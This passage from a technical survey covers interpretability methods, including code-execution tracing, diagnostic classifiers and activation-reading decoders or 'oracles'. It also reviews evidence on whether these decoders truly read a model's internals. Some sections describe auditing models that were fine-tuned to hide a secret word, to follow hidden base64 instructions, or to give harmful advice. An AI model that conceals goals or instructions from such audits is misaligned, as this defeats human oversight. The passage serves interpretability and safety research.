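CWM also shows that a general description can partly make up for not knowing the question in advance. A list of every local variable after every line lets the researcher ask afterwards which variable changed, or when one first exceeded ten. The list leaves out global variables and effects outside the program, so it doesn't help with questions about those. It also doesn't directly show whether a program will ever stop, because every recording has to end. Copet and colleagues asked CWM whether each of 230 programs would always stop, when half of them could run forever. CWM scored 37 percent when it had to answer immediately, whereas always answering that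 the program stops would have scored 50 percent. (To get credit for answering that a program may run forever, the model also had to give an input on which it does.) With a long written chain of reasoning, CWM reached 94 percent, but so did Qwen3-32B, a general model of the same size.

### Errors in CWM's written states

An independent study, *Debugging code world models* (Rahmani, 2026), identifies two ways a wrong written answer can be misleading. It tested CWM on chains of simple functions, each applied to the previous one's result. CWM was right on all 70 five-function chains that used numbers, lists and other data types besides text strings. On strings, its accuracy fell from 75 percent with two functions to 25 percent with five, even though it could usually carry out each function on its own.

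Rahmani attributes this to the way the model divides text into tokens. The characters "-." form one token when they stand alone, but that token isn't among the tokens for "a-.-.b". A model asked to split the longer string at "-." therefore has difficulty finding where to split it. The same problem could affect any diagnostic task whose answer depends on individual characters.

In the other experiment, CWM followed programs that repeatedly rearranged the values of five variables. Its accuracy fell sharply after more than 64 steps, usually because it miscopied the next line of the program, which made every later state wrong, rather than because it lost track of the variables. When Rahmani supplied the correct line each time, CWM got the final state right in 90 percent of programs with 128 steps. If mistakes are independent, that is about one wrong state in 1,200. Judging CWM only by its final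 answers in the first version would badly underestimate how well it updates a state.

### What a diagnostic classifier needs instead

To train a diagnostic classifier, the researcher still needs the model in memory to produce activations. With 16-bit weights, GPT-3 takes 350 GB, the same as for LoRA. A linear classifier that chooses among 210 beaker states would add only 12,288 × 210, or about 2.6 million, weights. Training a diagnostic classifier also saves computation, because the researcher runs the model forwards once for each text and never calculates gradients through it.

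The larger saving comes with the second question, because the researcher can train any number of classifiers on saved vectors without running GPT-3 again. Storing one vector for each of the seven beakers in all 14,628 Alchemy examples would take about 2.5 GB.

Which method a researcher can use depends on their access to the model. With open weights, they can use both. A company that sells fine-tuning may not let customers see activations, in which case a researcher could train the model to answer the diagnostic question but couldn't train a classifier on its activations. If a company offers only ordinary prompting, the researcher can use neither method and is left with behavioural probing.

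## Models trained to answer questions about activations

Joint training trains the model under study, or subject, to answer the diagnostic question. Since 2024, researchers have also developed methods that give the question to a second model, the decoder, along with the subject's activations. The subject can then stay unchanged. The decoder usually starts as a copy of the subject, because copies represent information in similar ways.

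Suppose we want to know whether the subject represents a film review as positive. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the subject on the review and save its activations at one layer.
2. Give the decoder a prompt with a placeholder token for each saved vector, followed by the question "Is this a positive sentiment?"
3. While the decoder processes the prompt, insert the saved vectors at the placeholders in an early layer.
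4. Read the decoder's answer.

The decoder never receives the words of the review, so its answer has to come from the vectors, the question, or what it learned in training.

### Decoders without extra training

A chat model can summarise a message in its prompt without special training. Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, reasoned that it might also summarise a vector put in the message's place. Their simplest prompt is a placeholder followed by "Please repeat the previous message". If the vector comes from token i at layer ℓ, and the placeholder is token s in the new prompt, the decoder makes one replacement at a chosen layer k:

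h̄_s^(k) = h_i^(ℓ).

The two layers can differ. Each Transformer layer adds to the vector it receives, so Chen and colleagues suggest that all layers share roughly one format. They mostly used Llama-2-70B-Chat as both subject and decoder, with five copies of the placeholder and k = 3.

Chen and colleagues tested SelfIE on TextWorld, the text adventures that Li, Nye and Andreas had also used. Each example has a passage describing actions, an object from the passage, and two possible states of that object, one true and one false. They gave the decoder the vector at the object's last mention and had it choose between the states. On 3,400 examples, SelfIE recovered 60 to 80 percent of the information about the objects' states, and it did better with vectors from later layers. This was about as good as a linear probe trained on 100 labelled examples.

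The percentages are classification accuracies. Guessing between the two states would score 50 percent, so 60 percent is a weak result. But the score also depends on how well the decoder follows instructions. The 70-billion-parameter model gave an answer other than the two options 3.84 percent of the time, compared with 27.17 percent for the 7-billion-parameter model. With these answers excluded, the small model was about as accurate as the large one.

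The wording of a prompt can affect whether a model's output contains information from an inserted vector. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) describes inserting vectors for scientific documents into Qwen3-4B-Instruct, without training a decoder. When the prompt asked for the document's topic, the model replied that the document was empty. When the prompt was "The following is a scientific abstract", the continuation contained some information about the topic.

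A further difficulty is that the decoder may keep writing after it has used up the information in the vector. If it writes "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the vector may have contained only "Mount Everest". Chen and colleagues therefore compare the probability of each output token with and without the inserted vector:

relevancy = P(t_i | prompt, earlier output, vector) − P(t_i | prompt, earlier output).

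Once the output includes "Mount Everest", the decoder can predict "tourist attraction" without the vector, so those words get a low score. But a high score doesn't mean that the vector contained the whole answer. A vector that only identifies a country could make the decoder much more likely to name that country's currency, even if the currency itself came from the decoder's training.

### Training the decoder to read vectors

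An untrained decoder receives vectors in a form it never met during its own training. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, addressed this by fine-tuning the decoder on activations with questions and answers about them. The training minimises

L = −Σ_t log P_D(a_t | question, activations, a_1 … a_(t−1)),

where D is the decoder and a_1, a_2 and so on are the tokens of the correct answer. This is ordinary next-token training on a verbalised task, as in joint training, but it changes only the decoder's weights.

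The training data are synthetic conversations in which an assistant has instructions to behave in some way, such as talking like a pirate. A typical question is "What is the assistant's tone?" In some examples, the decoder receives only activations from the user's message and the assistant's reply, so it has to infer the instructions from their effects on those activations.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) wanted a decoder that could also answer questions very unlike those it was trained on. They added seven yes-or-no classification tasks to the conversations, along with a task that needs no human labels. In that task, the decoder receives activations from up to 20 consecutive tokens and predicts up to 20 tokens before or after them. Training an adapter on the full mixture of about a million examples took 10 H100 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 H200 GPU-hours for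 Llama-3.3-70B.

Karvonen and colleagues add each vector v to the placeholder's own activation h after the second layer:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖.

The formula scales v to the same length as h before adding it. If h has length 10 and v has length 200, the decoder receives v scaled down to length 10. This lets one decoder read vectors from several layers, or differences between vectors, without separate tuning.

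The most demanding tests used subjects that other researchers had fine-tuned to keep secrets. In one, 20 versions of Gemma 2 had each learned to hint at a secret word without stating it. Karvonen and colleagues collected activations from prompts that didn't contain the word, then asked the oracle for it. The oracle, trained only on activations from the original Gemma, named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another test, a version of Llama followed hidden instructions written in base64, which encodes text as letters, digits and a few symbols. The oracle identified these instructions 59 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the best earlier internal method.

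They also gave the oracle the difference between an original model's activations and those of a copy fine-tuned on harmful advice. An automated auditor that used the oracle's descriptions scored 2 out of 5 on average, the same as when it used a specialised method. A score of 2 is for identifying the subject of the fine-tuning, such as risky financial advice, without noticing that the model's behaviour was bad.

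More varied training generally improved the oracle's results. It did best with the full mixture in ten of twelve combinations of model and test. On Qwen3-8B, adding the token-prediction task improved most results even when Karvonen and colleagues kept the total number of training examples at 400,000, so the gain came partly from variety.

### Describing a model's own computations

In *LatentQA*, the decoder learns about the subject's instructions from conversations. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) instead takes its training answers from experiments on the subject's internal workings. Its fine-tuned decoder, called an explainer, learns to give three kinds of answer.

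The first is a description of the inputs that activate a feature, which is a direction in the space of activations. For example, a direction that responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" could be described as "city names". The second is the result of an intervention, in which the experimenters run the subject on "Paris is the capital of", replace some activations with those from "Rome is the capital of", and record whether the prediction changes and to what. The third is the effect of removing part of the input, such as a hint in a multiple-choice question.

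The table compares ways of describing features of Llama-3.1-8B, with all scores out of 100. Feature scores measure agreement with reference descriptions. Scores for whole activations, which the explainers never trained on, measure how well each description predicts when the subject model produces a similar vector.

| Explainer | Held-out features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 49.7 |
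| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with vectors aligned first | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Copy the description of the nearest training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| SelfIE, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 43.3 |

Llama-3-8B explains Llama-3.1-8B, a later model from the same family, as well as Llama-3.1-8B explains itself. This seems to weaken Li, Guo and colleagues' conclusion that models have privileged access to their own internals. An explainer's success seems to depend on how closely its activations resemble those of the model it explains, and Li, Guo and colleagues also found that this similarity predicts success. On whole activations, a trained Qwen did worse than an untrained Llama, so extra training can't always make up for a mismatch between the models.

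Qwen3-8B predicted the full result of interventions on itself 64.0 percent of the time, compared with 54.1 percent for a trained Llama and 5.0 percent for an untrained Qwen. For removed hints, the figures were 83.4, 58.1 and 8.9 percent. But the hint task doesn't give the explainer any activations, so a copy of Qwen might do well simply because it would answer the question as the subject does.

### Does the answer come from the subject?

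The main criticism of these methods is that a capable decoder could answer correctly without learning anything about the subject beyond the subject's input. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this on facts used in earlier studies, such as a country's currency. They compared a decoder trained by Pan and colleagues' method with Patchscopes, an untrained method much like SelfIE. As a baseline, they gave the decoder's original model the input text and the question, with no activations.

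They also trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, then asked an ordinary Llama to answer from that reconstruction. These are the percentages of correct answers for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Fact | Trained decoder | Patchscopes | Original text | Reconstructed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 79 | 31 | 82 | 82 |
| Food's country | 45 | 21 | 58 | 59 |
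| Athlete's position | 66 | 41 | 59 | 58 |
| Athlete's sport | 84 | 73 | 76 | 76 |
| Product's company | 67 | 32 | 67 | 68 |
| Star's constellation | 41 | 28 | 43 | 42 |

The trained decoder and the text-only baseline both average 64 percent. The decoder must get some information from the vectors, since nothing else identifies the country in the question. But it may recover only the country's name and supply the currency from its own knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues call such recovery "text inversion". High scores on these facts therefore don't show that the decoder has read any of the subject model's knowledge.

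To separate what the subject model knew from what the decoder knew, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues invented people, each with a country of origin and favourite foods, drinks, music, sports and games. They fine-tuned the subject, but not the decoder, on biographies of these people. In the first version, the facts fitted the names, so a model could guess a person's country from the name alone. The trained decoder got 72 percent of countries right. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, the decoder got 3 percent right, and its answers matched the original facts better than the ones the subject had learned. With invented names and invented facts, it got nothing right.

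The last result comes from a harsh test, because the decoder had to write made-up words it had never seen. A further experiment gives stronger evidence. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues taught the invented facts to the decoder and gave it activations from a subject that had never learned them. A decoder that reported only the subject's knowledge should have failed, but the trained decoder averaged 27 percent across the six kinds of fact, about the same as the 24 percent it averaged when the subject had learned them too. Each kind had at most ten possible values, so some correct answers may be lucky guesses, but none can have come from the subject's knowledge.

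### Replies and better tests

Karvonen and colleagues respond with tests in which the answer isn't in the input and the decoder can't otherwise know it. The secret-word test is the best of these because the word differs among the 20 subjects, so an oracle that recovered only the prompt would have to guess. The base64 test is weaker evidence, because the prompt contains the instructions in coded form.

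They also built their own version of the invented people, with shuffled facts. Given activations from a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva", the oracles for open models named the right fact about 14 percent of the time, up from about 5 percent without training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 percent. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the facts may be hard for any method to find. Linear probes had reached only 25 percent on a related dataset. A useful control would give the trained oracle activations for the same names from a subject model that had never seen the biographies, to show how many of the correct answers are guesses.

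These successes have been hard to repeat on practical tasks. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, a 2026 study of the released Qwen3 oracles, reports that they gave answers too vague to be proved wrong and confidently made up details when pressed for them. It attributes many apparent successes to text inversion, which the token-prediction task may encourage by rewarding the oracle for recovering nearby words.

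In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to make text inversion less useful during training. They had a language model split the subject's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The oracle has to answer using activations from the first part, and the answer should be hard to guess from that part's text alone. Replacing the *LatentQA* conversations with these questions raised the score on their new set of tests from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. Further changes, including using activations from five neighbouring layers, raised it to 0.435. Bauer and colleagues still found that the oracle often made things up, and they describe the overall capability gains as marginal.

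Some apparent failures came from how researchers read the answers. On one yes-or-no task, the original oracle was 50 percent accurate because it nearly always answered "No". But it gave "Yes" relatively more probability when "Yes" was correct. On a measure that uses these probabilities, it scored 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Scoring a list of candidates also works well for the secret words. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compares five ways of estimating an oracle's confidence on four oracles. Scoring each possible word directly gave the highest accuracy on all four and best separated right answers from wrong ones. When the oracle wrote freely, agreement among twenty sampled answers gave the best-calibrated confidence. Bauer and colleagues found that requiring at least 80 percent agreement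 among ten samples raised the share of correct answers from 46.6 to 94.3 percent, but only 19.4 percent of the items met that threshold.

Agreement between an oracle's answers doesn't show where they came from, since the oracle may make the same wrong guess every time. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) proposes using two models. The first reconstructs a text from the activation without seeing the question, and the second answers from that text alone. A researcher can then check whether the reconstruction contains the answer. This makes the decoder's own contribution easier to spot, but a model trained to reconstruct the input may leave out anything the subject model has added.

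*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs no labelled answers. One model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Reinforcement learning trains both to make the rebuilt activation match the original. This rewards descriptions that include whatever the activation contains, but it doesn't penalise false statements if the activation can still be rebuilt. The method produces a general description instead of answering a chosen question, and Bauer and colleagues expect it to provide a better starting point for training oracles.

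### What changes from joint training

Joint training and trained decoders both teach a language model to answer verbalised questions by predicting the next token. They differ in which model learns and what it reads:

| | Joint-training version | Untrained decoder | Trained decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights that training changes | The subject's | None | The decoder's |
| Input when answering | Text | The subject's activations and a question | The subject's activations and a question |
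| Labelled answers | Needed for each question | Not needed | Needed in training, but not for every new question |
| Choice of layer | No | Yes | Yes |

With a decoder, the researcher no longer has to choose the question before training the subject. The same decoder can answer new questions about saved activations, though its answers may be less reliable the further a question is from its training. The researcher must again choose which layer to read. Bauer and colleagues got their best single-layer results about 62 percent of the way through the network, but a poor result at another layer could mean either that the information is missing there or that the decoder can't extract it.

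The translation into text is less strict in *LatentQA* than in Alchemy, because a language model wrote the questions and answers, and no fixed rule gives each state one description. This allows far more varied questions, but Bauer and colleagues think activations often don't contain the answers, in which case training on those questions teaches the decoder to guess.

The researcher still needs access to the subject model's activations and a decoder that can read them. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues trained a decoder based on Ministral to read Llama's activations, and it got 0 to 20 percent of the facts right, depending on the kind of fact. A decoder based on Llama got 41 to 84 percent right. So usually only the owner of a closed model can build a good decoder for it.

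Training cannot have taught the subject model the answer if that model is left unchanged. But there is more reason to worry about what the probe itself has learned, because the decoder has billions of parameters and a great deal of knowledge. A wrong answer could mean that the activation lacks the information or that the oracle cannot put it into words. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) draws this distinction and describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. A diagnostic classifier may still be the better choice for a narrow question with labelled examples. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles trained further on specific tasks consistently failed to beat simple linear probes.

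Most of these decoders also show at best what the subject encodes, not whether it uses the information. Li, Guo and colleagues' intervention task is an exception, because its correct answers record how the subject's output changes when someone alters its activations. However, the explainer only predicts this change, and only 64 percent of its predictions are fully correct, so a researcher who needs to be sure still has to run the intervention.
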